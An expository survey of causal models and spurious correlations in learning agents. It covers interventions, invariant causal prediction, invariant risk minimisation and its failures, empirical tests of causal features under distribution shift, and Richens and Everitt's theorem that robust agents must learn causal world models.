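# Causal models and spurious correlations in learning agents: why causal structure protects, and when the learned structure is wrong

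## Causal models, interventions and spurious correlations

A causal model describes mathematically which variables in a system influence which others, and how. An ordinary statistical model of a hospital's records predicts a patient's chance of recovery given that she took a certain drug. A causal model also predicts her chance of recovery if someone gave her the drug when she would not otherwise have taken it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes causal inference as the science of the consequences of such interventions. Studying these consequences requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

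The difference matters to any system that learns from data and then acts. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and its reward is a number that measures how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Each of its actions is an intervention, but much of the data it learns from may only record correlations that occurred while someone else was acting, or while no one was.

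### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, with no path of arrows leading from a variable back to itself. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If a modeller adds a variable that carries the whole influence of X on Y, two arrows through the new variable replace the arrow from X to Y. The missing arrows express most of the graph's assumptions. If there is no arrow from X to Y, then changing X while holding Y's parents fixed makes no difference to Y.

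The graph leaves open how strong an influence is or what form it takes. Structural equations fill that in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob on high (3), the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Suppose somebody pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. To represent this, the modeller replaces the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changes pass only forward along the arrows. In the theory, an intervention is this replacement of an equation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as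 do(Flame = 1). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action, so a gust of wind can qualify.

Most systems also contain chance. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables V inside it; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its parents and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. Drawing background values at random and solving the equations produces ordinary observational data. Doing the same after replacing the equation for X with a constant x produces data from the distribution P(V | do(X = x)). A randomised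 trial makes this replacement physically, because a coin flip decides who gets the drug instead of whatever normally would.

One need not know the equations to calculate the effect of an intervention. If the graph is right and no two variables share a common cause that the graph omits, the observational distribution is a product with one factor per variable, P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents. An intervention on X deletes the factors that belong to X and keeps all the others:

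P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable Vᵢ that is not in X,

for values v that agree with x, and zero for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. Everything in it rests on the assumption that the mechanisms are separate, so that seizing control of one leaves the others working as before.

### A worked example

Let C be a hidden variable that equals 0 or 1 with equal probability. Given C, X and Y each independently match its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise take the opposite value. The graph is X ← C → Y. C is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y correlate although neither affects the other.

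Observing X = 1 gives evidence about C, and through C about Y. The probability that X and Y are both 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. Dividing by P(X = 1) = 0.5 gives P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.82. For the intervention, the truncated factorisation deletes the factor for X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the same as P(Y = 1) without the intervention.

Suppose an agent earns 1 whenever Y = 1 and can pay 0.2 to set X to 1. If it goes by the records, it expects 0.82 − 0.2 = 0.62 from paying and 0.5 from leaving X alone, so it pays. It actually gets 0.3. The regret, which is how much less the agent achieves than the best possible policy would, is 0.2 a round, and the agent would go on paying at any price below 0.32. More records of the same kind would only make it surer of the 0.82. (An agent that kept learning from the rounds it paid for would soon notice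 that Y comes up 1 only half the time. One that learns from a fixed log has no such chance.)

An agent that only has to guess Y can still use X, because seeing X makes it right 82% of the time instead of 50%. A correlate can help an agent predict an outcome even if changing it would not help control that outcome, so whether a correlation is spurious depends on the decision. Here, a spurious correlation is a dependence in the training data that does not reflect the causal relation the decision depends on, and that can vanish or reverse when conditions change.

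An agent can also make the opposite mistake and give up something harmless. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and 0.12 on other days. If she instead intervenes on whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way. A banana has a value of 1 to her and a migraine has a value of −20. If she relies on the correlation, she expects about −12 with the banana and −2.4 without it, so she doesn't eat it. The interventional figures are −4.2 and −5.2, so she should eat it. The entry adds that if Cheryl knows she is intervening, she no longer believes that the deficiency governs her choice, and the two calculations agree. Whether a learning agent gets that benefit depends on whether its data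 come from its own free choices.

### Where spurious correlations come from

A common cause of the action and the outcome is the source of spurious correlation that receives the most attention, and it is most harmful when it hides a real effect of the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Patients younger than 0.4 recover under treatment 0, while treatment 1 works only below a lower threshold, say 0.3. In the clinic's log, nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%, against 30% for treatment 1. An agent that learns from the log without seeing ages therefore picks the worse treatment. Adding ages to the log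 would reveal the problem but not solve it, because no younger patient received treatment 0.

A correlation can also reflect a real causal link that runs opposite to the direction the decision depends on. Fire engines and fires occur together because people call the engines to fires, so keeping the engines in the garage would not prevent fires.

Selecting data can create dependence between unrelated variables. If we toss two fair coins many times and keep only the tosses with at least one head, then among those tosses a tail on the first coin guarantees a head on the second, while a head on the first leaves the chance of a head on the second at one half. The same thing can happen when a training set contains only successful episodes. If either skill or luck is enough for success, the two will look like substitutes.

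Spurious correlations can also arise by coincidence. An irrelevant yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exactly matching ten labels set by fair coin flips. Among a thousand such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 62%. More data of the same kind removes coincidental correlations but not those from other sources. Much of the theory ignores coincidence by assuming that the true probabilities are known, a simplification that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. A learning agent with many inputs and few examples cannot make that assumption.

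### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what seeing X implies about Y. Intervention concerns what happens to Y if one sets X. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if X had been different, given what actually happened.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate all three levels with one example. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients have hypertension, and nobody else does. Physicians prescribe a drug to nine in ten patients with hypertension and one in ten without. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. At the level of association, it looks excellent, because 74% of those who took it survive, against 32% of those who did not. At the level of intervention, it is harmful, because 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% if no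 one did. The third level, counterfactuals, shows that the physicians were nonetheless choosing well. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about nine in ten of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it.

To calculate the counterfactual figures, we first use what happened to a patient to update the probabilities of the background variables, then replace the equation for the drug, and then solve the equations again. No trial can treat a patient who has already died, so we cannot in general answer questions of this kind by experiment. However, Yang and Bareinboim identify some counterfactual quantities that suitably designed experiments can estimate in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*.

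Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that if one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that the facts at a lower level of the hierarchy fix all the facts at a higher one. Associations never fix the effects of all interventions, because for every model there is another that generates the same observational data but differs in the effect of some intervention. Where the data contain a dependence, one can build the second model by letting a single background variable drive everything, so that no variable in the model affects any other. Where the data contain no dependence, one can add an effect that ordinary observation never reveals. In one of their examples, treatment and recovery look like two independent coin flips in the observational data, but imposing the treatment raises recovery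 from 50% to 75%.

Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain of three variables with its reversal and show that the two generate identical data. If C is the middle variable and each link copies with probability 0.9, then X → C → Y, Y → C → X and the worked example's original X ← C → Y all give the same joint distribution, even when C is observed. Setting X to 1 yields Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the other two. At a price of 0.2, the agent should pay to set X to 1 in the first model and refuse in the others, but it cannot learn which model is correct from any amount of passive data.

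The theorem allows effects to be learned from observation, but only with assumptions beyond the data. Given the correct graph and no hidden common causes, the truncated factorisation computes every interventional distribution from observational data. In the drug example, the physicians acted on hypertension, so it is enough to compare treated and untreated patients separately among those with and without hypertension, then average the results by how common each group is. This recovers the 25% and the 40%. In the worked example, a record of C would allow the same adjustment. Hidden confounders usually prevent this, and Bareinboim and colleagues regard their absence as too strong an assumption for most real settings. They give two models with the same graph, including the hidden common cause, and the same data, in which setting X to 1 produces Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the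 other. The graph must also be obtained, either from prior knowledge or from algorithms that recover parts of it under further assumptions, such as that no two effects happen to cancel.

### Explicit and implicit causal models

An explicit causal model is a graph with equations or probabilities that a person wrote down or an algorithm estimated. People can read, query and edit it, but it may not match the world. In their work on reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the environment's true structural model, which the agent never sees, from the causal diagram the agent uses to reason about the environment.

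Most neural networks are not built with such a diagram. If they have a causal model, it is implicit in how their outputs change from one situation to another. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that agents have adapted to a wide range of tasks without explicitly learning or reasoning with causal models. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal graph from the choices of an agent that adapts well enough.

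The game with the hidden C shows what attributing an implicit model to a network involves. Suppose a network that wants Y = 1 bets on Y whenever it sees X = 1, but refuses to pay even a small price to set X. Its behaviour fits a graph in which X predicts Y without influencing it. A second network makes the same bets but also pays the 0.2 to set X, which fits a graph with a directed path from X to Y. Their predictions alone would not distinguish them. In an explicit model, the second network's error would be an arrow that a person could find by reading the graph and remove by hand. In the network, a tester can find the error only by offering it the chance to pay to set X, and the results cover only the interventions the tester tries. However, an explicit graph can be easy to read and still be wrong.

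## Predicting from causes: which shifts it survives and what it costs

A correlation that helps an agent predict an outcome can stop being useful after a distribution shift, when the data the agent meets is distributed differently from its training data. The argument for predicting from causes is that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes still holds after shifts that break other correlations. This can be proved under certain assumptions. But in a test on 16 real prediction tasks, predictors that used only causes did worse than predictors that used every available feature, even after a shift.

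### Why the relation to direct causes stays fixed

An intervention on variables other than the target Y leaves the factor for Y unchanged in the truncated factorisation, so a predictor that estimates Y from all its direct causes keeps working. This is a case of invariance, which means that the relation between some inputs and the target stays the same across domains. A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one year of a survey. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove the result for linear models, both for interventions that set a variable to a value and for milder ones that only disturb it.

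Most other sets of features lack this property. Suppose X0 affects X1 and X1 affects Y. X0 predicts Y until someone sets X1 from outside, after which X0 carries no information about Y. An incomplete list of direct causes can fail too. If Y depends on both income and age, the coefficient in a regression on income alone includes part of the effect of age, and the size of that part depends on how strongly income and age correlate in the domain. Effects of Y are also unreliable predictors, because an intervention can change the mechanism that relates them to Y.

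### A cause and an effect as predictors

Let X1 have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

- Y = X1 + noise of variance 1
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 0.25

where the noise terms have mean 0 and are independent of each other and of X1. X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. The predictor that uses X1 alone has a mean squared error of 1, which is the variance of the noise in Y. X2 is a sharper signal, with a quarter of the noise. The best predictor weights the two signals 1 to 4, in inverse proportion to their noise, which gives 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X2 and an error of 0.2. As long as nothing changes, ignoring X2 makes the error five times as large.

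If the noise in X2 grows to variance v, the predictor that uses both features misses Y by 0.2 times the noise in Y minus 0.8 times the noise in X2, so its mean squared error is 0.04 + 0.64v. At v = 1 that is 0.68, still better than the causal predictor. The two predictors have equal error at v = 1.5, six times the variance in training. The error is far larger if the relationship reverses and X2 becomes −Y plus the original noise. It is then 5.96, with 2.56 from X1, 3.24 from the noise in Y and 0.16 from the noise in X2.

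| What changes after training | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Noise in X2 grows to variance 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Noise in X2 grows to variance 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 becomes −Y plus noise | 5.96 | 1 |
| Y becomes −X1 plus noise | 0.36 | 5 |

In the last row, the change is in the equation for Y. The causal predictor now has the wrong sign, while X2 still tracks Y closely. Relying on X1 protects against changes in how X2 arises, but when the change is in how Y arises, X2 is the safer predictor. You can't tell from a single domain's data which change to expect.

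### The minimax guarantee

Take any linear predictor aX1 + bX2 and let an adversary set the two features to whatever values x₁ and x₂ he likes. Y then equals x₁ plus noise, and the error is

1 + ((1 − a)x₁ − bx₂)².

The adversary can make this arbitrarily large unless a = 1 and b = 0, so only the causal predictor has a bounded worst case.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the general form. Let Q range over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce. Then the predictor f that minimises

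sup over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))]

is the one that applies Y's own causal mechanism to Y's direct causes. This is a minimax guarantee, because it minimises the maximum error. It rests on three assumptions:

- The features include every direct cause of Y.
- The mechanism that produces Y, including its noise, is the same in the new domain.
- The new domain differs from the old one only through interventions on the features, and these may be of any size.

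An unrecorded variable that affects both Y and one of its recorded causes violates the first assumption and also makes the noise in Y depend on that cause. Under the third assumption, predictors are compared by their worst case over unlimited shifts. A particular new hospital or survey year is rarely near that worst case, so the guarantee can hold and still be a poor guide to choosing a predictor. In the table, the causal predictor has the better worst case over all changes to X2 but predicts less well whenever the change is modest. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal features likewise gave the best accuracy in the new domain only once the shift was strong.

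The guarantee leads from a causal model to robustness. (Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents goes the other way, from robustness to a causal model.)

### Invariant causal prediction

If direct causes predict invariantly, one can look for causes by looking for invariance. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, invariant causal prediction, which needs data from several domains:

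1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in all domains.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level, say 5%.
3. Output the features that all the remaining subsets share.

The set of true direct causes passes the test with probability at least 95%. The output is the intersection of all the sets that pass, so when the true set passes, the output can contain only direct causes. The chance of naming even one false cause is therefore at most 5%. The user does not need to know how the domains differ, provided that nothing intervened on Y.

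This caution means the procedure can miss a cause, as the example with X1 and X2 shows. Suppose two domains differ only in the noise of X2. Y has variance 2 in both, so the empty subset passes the test and the output is empty. If the domains differ in the mean of X1 instead, then with enough data the empty subset and {X2} fail, {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, and the output is X1. The procedure can identify a cause only if that cause varies between domains, so with a single domain it identifies none.

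The number of feature subsets to test doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features. The features must also be variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out raw images, since no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. And if the noise in Y differs between domains, the test rejects even the set of true causes.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove these limits by learning the features along with the predictor. Their motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass is strong but varies between countries, which is a reason to discard it. Ordinary training pools the two sets of photographs and minimises the average error, so it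 loses the information about how the link varies.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier w on top of it is optimal in every training domain. If Rᵉ is the error in domain e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

This is hard to solve, because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

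minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The penalty is zero in a domain if no small rescaling of the predictor's output reduces the error there. The number λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

In the example, let the two training domains again differ only in the variance v of X2's noise, which is 0.25 in one and 1 in the other. For a predictor aX1 + bX2, the penalty vanishes in a domain if (a + b)² + b² + b²v = a + 2b. Only the left side depends on v, so the equation can hold in both domains only if b = 0. Then a² = a, so a is 0 or 1, and a = 0 gives the larger error. With a large enough λ, IRM therefore finds the causal predictor from the same two domains in which invariant causal prediction identifies no causes. This is possible because IRM selects the most accurate invariant predictor without having to establish each cause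 with certainty.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was below five, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so a classifier using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They coloured the images so that colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far from the 73.0% of a network given the test images in grey.

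The success did not carry over to harder problems, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) soon gave a theoretical explanation. It analyses a model where the label generates some features in the same way in every domain and others in a way that varies by domain. Even with unlimited data from each domain and observations that mix the features linearly, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more training domains than dimensions of varying features. With fewer domains, IRM relies on the varying features, and a predictor that uses only those features can satisfy IRM's constraint with a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. The digits met the condition because they had two training domains and one varying feature, colour. For images in general, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more varying dimensions than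 training domains.

Their result for non-linear mixtures is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training domains. But it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input from any domain whose feature averages lie far enough from those in training. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The construction works because high-dimensional data cluster tightly around their averages, so a flexible predictor can match the invariant one inside the training clusters and behave in any way outside them.

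A second failure comes from replacing the original problem with the practical one. The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the error, and a predictor can pass that check without being invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues knew of a trivial case, a predictor that always outputs zero, and left open whether the error term would rule out all such predictors. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), by Kamath and colleagues, shows that it does not. In very simple problems modelled on the coloured digits, the practical version can select a predictor that is not invariant and does worse in new domains than one produced by ordinary training.

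Others then proposed variants, such as risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their proofs to several of these. Two of IRM's four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later compared methods of this kind on image datasets under equal conditions, and no method consistently beat ordinary training. IRM now serves mostly as a baseline. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the methods' poor results to the small number of training domains. With only a handful of domains, it is impossible to verify the conditions that would guarantee success, such as the domains together covering every combination of causal and spurious factors. Methods that push towards invariance anyway can discard information that an invariant predictor needs. Vuong and colleagues note that averaging several trained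 models, which discards less, has improved on ordinary training by a wide margin. Training on more varied domains addresses the shortage directly.

### Causal features on real data

IRM may fail because the algorithms cannot find the causes, and a person who knew the causes might still be able to build a more robust predictor. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task divided naturally into domains. They trained models on some domains and measured accuracy both in those domains and in one held out from training.

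For each task, they sorted the features by hand after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. A broader category, "arguably causal", also included features that plausibly affect the target and features that affect the target but may also be affected by it. For predicting diabetes, sex, education, marital status and former smoking were causal. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis changes how people live. They put high blood pressure and heart disease in a separate group of likely effects.

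These rules produced short causal lists, with 4 of 23 features for predicting income and 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. Nastl and Hardt then trained a range of models on each list, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and, where the data allowed, IRM and related methods.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all features were more accurate than models trained only on causal features, both inside and outside the training domains. The causal models were also no more stable, since their accuracy dropped at least as much from the old domain to the new one. Adding likely effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM and REx typically performed no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. Algorithms that select causes automatically, such as invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or chose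 features that did no better than the hand-picked ones. Reclassifying single features did not change these results.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, not that the theory is refuted. They think it is now up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods do better.

### Why the causal features lost

The results have at least three possible explanations, which can all be true at once: the shifts were too mild, the lists of causes were incomplete, and the mechanisms behind the targets differed between domains.

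Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets with the widest gaps (income, public health coverage and voting) for concept shift, a change between domains in how the target depends on the features. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal showed the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income data, while many non-causal features showed little or none. This difference in stability would help explain why using all the features worked better than using only the "causes". Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that there were unrecorded confounders.

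The inference is plausible but does not necessarily follow. The plots show concept shift one feature at a time, and a single direct cause need not predict stably even when the complete set does. For example, birthplace is a genuine cause of income, but the income gap between people born in two different places may well vary from state to state. Machlanski and colleagues also simulate a case where the causal predictor does better once the influence of the other features reverses sign. But these "non-causal" features appear in the equation that generates the target. If that equation is read causally, they are causes too, and the simulation changes the target's own mechanism, which the minimax guarantee excludes. The simulation illustrates how much a reversal can hurt prediction, but it is little evidence about whether causes are the right features to keep.

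Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the problem to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. In data on food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and whether it receives them. They also explain that features that are neither causes nor effects of the target can help because they can stand in for the hidden variable.

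In the earlier example, suppose that half the noise in Y, with variance 0.5, comes from an unrecorded cause H, and that a new feature X3 equals H plus noise of variance 0.125. X3 has no effect on Y. The predictor X1 + 0.8 X3 has an error of 0.6, against 1 for the causal predictor, X1 alone. If the average of H then rises by 2 in a new domain, the error of the causal predictor rises to 5, while the error of the predictor with X3 rises only to 0.76. The non-causal feature makes the predictor more robust to this shift because it carries information about the unrecorded cause.

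Reddy and colleagues compared methods on eight of the benchmark datasets. With all features, boosted decision trees averaged 77.00% accuracy in new domains and IRM 64.89%. These averages are over random settings of each method, without tuning, which may favor methods that are easy to set up. The boosted trees scored 69.92% in new domains with the causal features, 76.72% with the arguably causal ones and 77.00% with everything. On these datasets, nearly all the loss came from the causal list omitting features that may well be causes. Dropping the rest lowered the trees' accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point, and a plain neural network did slightly better without them, at 73.84% against 73.29%.

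It is harder to show that hidden confounders are responsible. Reddy and colleagues point out that the distribution of the features, the distribution of the target and the relations between them all differ across domains in these datasets, as they would if a confounder shifted. But the same differences would appear if the features shifted and the mechanism that produces the target changed. Their example allows for both explanations, because states also have different eligibility rules for food stamps.

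Causal structure may be more useful for mildly favouring some features than for filtering others out. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that constructs new features from tabular data, guided by an approximate causal graph. Under artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms intact, its performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-guided methods. On census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance across three shifts, either between US states or from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three, one of the correlation-guided methods did worse than a model with no constructed features. The census results are stronger evidence, because the artificial shifts favour a causal method by design. But they compare ways of constructing features, and do not show that a model gains by discarding any.

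### What a few samples from the new domain add

In all these comparisons, the predictor is trained without labelled data from the new domain. Often a few labelled examples are available, and then the aim is to do well in that particular domain rather than in the worst imaginable one. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study when partial causal knowledge helps in this situation, using linear regression with plentiful data from an old domain and little from a new one.

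The paper's main example is a disease with two causes and two symptoms, in which every noise term has variance 1. In the new domain, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its relation to the disease. A predictor that uses only the two causes has an error of 1 for any t. Adding the stable symptom halves the error to 1/2, again for any t, so leaving it out gains no robustness. A predictor that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three up to t ≈ 1.22 and stays below that of the causes alone up to t ≈ 2.45. With no hidden confounders, the best predictor under large shifts therefore uses every feature except the shifted effects of the target and anything downstream of them.

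Choosing that set, however, requires knowing the graph and which mechanisms have shifted, and data from old domains may not reveal either. If the available domains differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone, which is correct but incomplete. A predictor based on it fails when the second cause shifts. IRM does no better here, because it selects the predictor with all four features.

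With only partial knowledge, the learner instead has a list of candidate feature sets and must choose among them using the few new samples. Kostin and colleagues show that this choice depends on the risk margin Δ, the difference between a candidate's error in the new domain and that of the best candidate. Their procedure splits the new samples in half. It uses the first half to fit a model from scratch and discards every candidate that lies too far from that model. If no candidates remain, it returns the model fitted from scratch, so a bad list does little harm. Otherwise, it uses the second half to form a weighted combination of the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats until there are no more to discard.

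When the best candidate is good and the old data are plentiful, the number of new samples required is on the order of log(number of remaining candidates)/Δ, plus a minimum that grows with the number of features. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new samples can require on the order of 1/Δ² instead. Kostin and colleagues also prove that with two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ new samples, every algorithm has, in some cases, a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8, even with unlimited data from the old domain.

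For X1 and X2, changing the variance of X2's noise to 1 leaves a margin of 0.32 between the two predictors. At variance 1.45 the margin is only 0.032, so telling them apart takes about ten times as many samples, although a wrong choice then matters little. Reversing X2 gives a margin of 4.96, and very few samples beyond the minimum are enough. In linear models where the shift adds to the variables, the margin between stable and unstable predictors grows with the square of the shift. Causal knowledge therefore saves the most data when the shift is large. When the shift is small, it is usually better to keep the model with all features.

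In the four-feature example, the procedure also did poorly under moderate shifts when it had only four new samples. It could not reliably discard the unstable candidates, and its error rose above that of the best stable predictor, with a larger gap when there were more candidates. With eight samples, the problem was much smaller. Kostin and colleagues then tried the procedure on measurements of gene activity, a system with many unrecorded variables. No set of genes passed the invariance test, so they had to start from all 512 possible feature sets, as they would with no causal knowledge.

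## What an agent robust to many shifts must have learned

The minimax guarantee shows that causal knowledge can make a predictor robust, but it leaves open whether other things can too, such as regularities that a large neural network picks up without representing causes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for a broad class of decision tasks, if an agent keeps choosing well under a large enough set of shifts, the causal model of its environment can be recovered from its choices, whatever its architecture or training. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* places this result among attempts to prove "selection theorems", which state that any agent selected for a certain kind of performance has a certain property.

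### The setting

Richens and Everitt describe a decision task with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that includes one node for the agent's decision and another for its utility. The arrows into the decision node come from whatever the agent observes before choosing. The utility is a number that depends on the decision and on some features of the environment. All other nodes are chance variables, which describe the environment, and the agent may be unable to observe most of them. The set of chance variables must be causally sufficient, meaning that it includes every common cause of its members.

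The task must also meet two conditions. First, the decision must affect the utility only directly, not through changes to the environment, as when a classifier labels a picture. Second, the best policy must depend on the distribution of the chance variables. If one policy were best under every distribution, an agent could follow it and be robust without knowing anything about its environment.

The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention replaces the value of a variable with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it at a constant, adding 2 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. Since the function ignores all other variables, one can define the intervention without knowing the causal graph. An intervention that made Y depend on X, however, would create a cycle if Y already caused X, so one would need to know the graph to rule that out. A mixture applies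 one of several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The agent receives a description of the shift and responds with a policy, without retraining.

Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She cannot try out random prescriptions, so to choose well she has to work out the consequences from what she knows about how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

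### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Suppose an agent guesses the value of a binary variable X that it cannot see. It earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. X equals 1 with probability p. An observer knows the reward rule but not p, and sees only the guesses. If the agent guesses 1, the observer learns only that p is at least 0.5.

Now the observer introduces a shift that sets X to 0 with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so that X equals 1 with probability (1 − q)p. An optimal agent guesses 1 as long as this exceeds 0.5 and guesses 0 once it is lower. It therefore switches where (1 − q)p = 0.5. If the switch comes at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The agent never states a probability, but the point at which it switches reveals one exactly. (If the agent guesses 0 to begin with, the observer mixes in X = 1 instead.)

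The same method reveals the arrows in the causal graph. Suppose there is one other hidden binary variable, Z. The observer repeats the procedure and finds the switch at q = 0.444 with Z fixed at 1, and at q = 0.167 with Z fixed at 0. X therefore equals 1 with probability 0.9 when Z is set to 1, and 0.6 when Z is set to 0. Setting Z changes the probability that X equals 1, so Z is a cause of X. If Z had been an effect of X, the switch would have stayed at 0.375 both times, however strongly the two correlate. With more variables, the observer holds all the others fixed while changing Z, to distinguish a direct arrow from a path through other variables.

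Once the observer knows how X depends on Z, it can solve for z, the probability that Z equals 1. When nobody intervenes on Z, X equals 1 with probability 0.8, so 0.8 = 0.9z + 0.6(1 − z), which gives z = 2/3. If Z had causes of its own, the observer could intervene on them, infer the new probability of X from the new switch point, and solve for z again. The general proof works in this way from the variables that directly affect the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those. An agent rewarded only for guessing X must therefore have correctly learned the whole network of causes that leads to X.

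### The three theorems

Theorem 1 states that, for almost all tasks that meet its conditions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables that directly or indirectly influence utility. To recover these from the policies, an observer must know the list of variables and the utility function. The exceptions are finely tuned cases that have probability zero under any smooth distribution over environments. For example, if X affects the spread of Y but not its average, and expected utility depends only on the average, the agent's choices never reveal X's influence. Outside such cases, the policies determine the effects of all interventions on the variables that influence utility. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, passive observation almost never determines all of these effects.

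Real agents are not optimal, so Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ under every shift. In the guessing game, the regret from the wrong guess is |2(1 − q)p − 1|, and the agent may switch at any q where this is at most δ. If p is 0.8, the observer's estimate of it can then lie anywhere from 0.8/(1 + δ) to 0.8/(1 − δ), which is 0.76 to 0.84 for δ = 0.05 and 0.73 to 0.89 for δ = 0.1. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that when the regret is small, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to it. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones. With a regret of 0.05, it could miss an influence that moves the probability of X from 0.80 to 0.82, but not one that moves it from 0.6 to 0.9.

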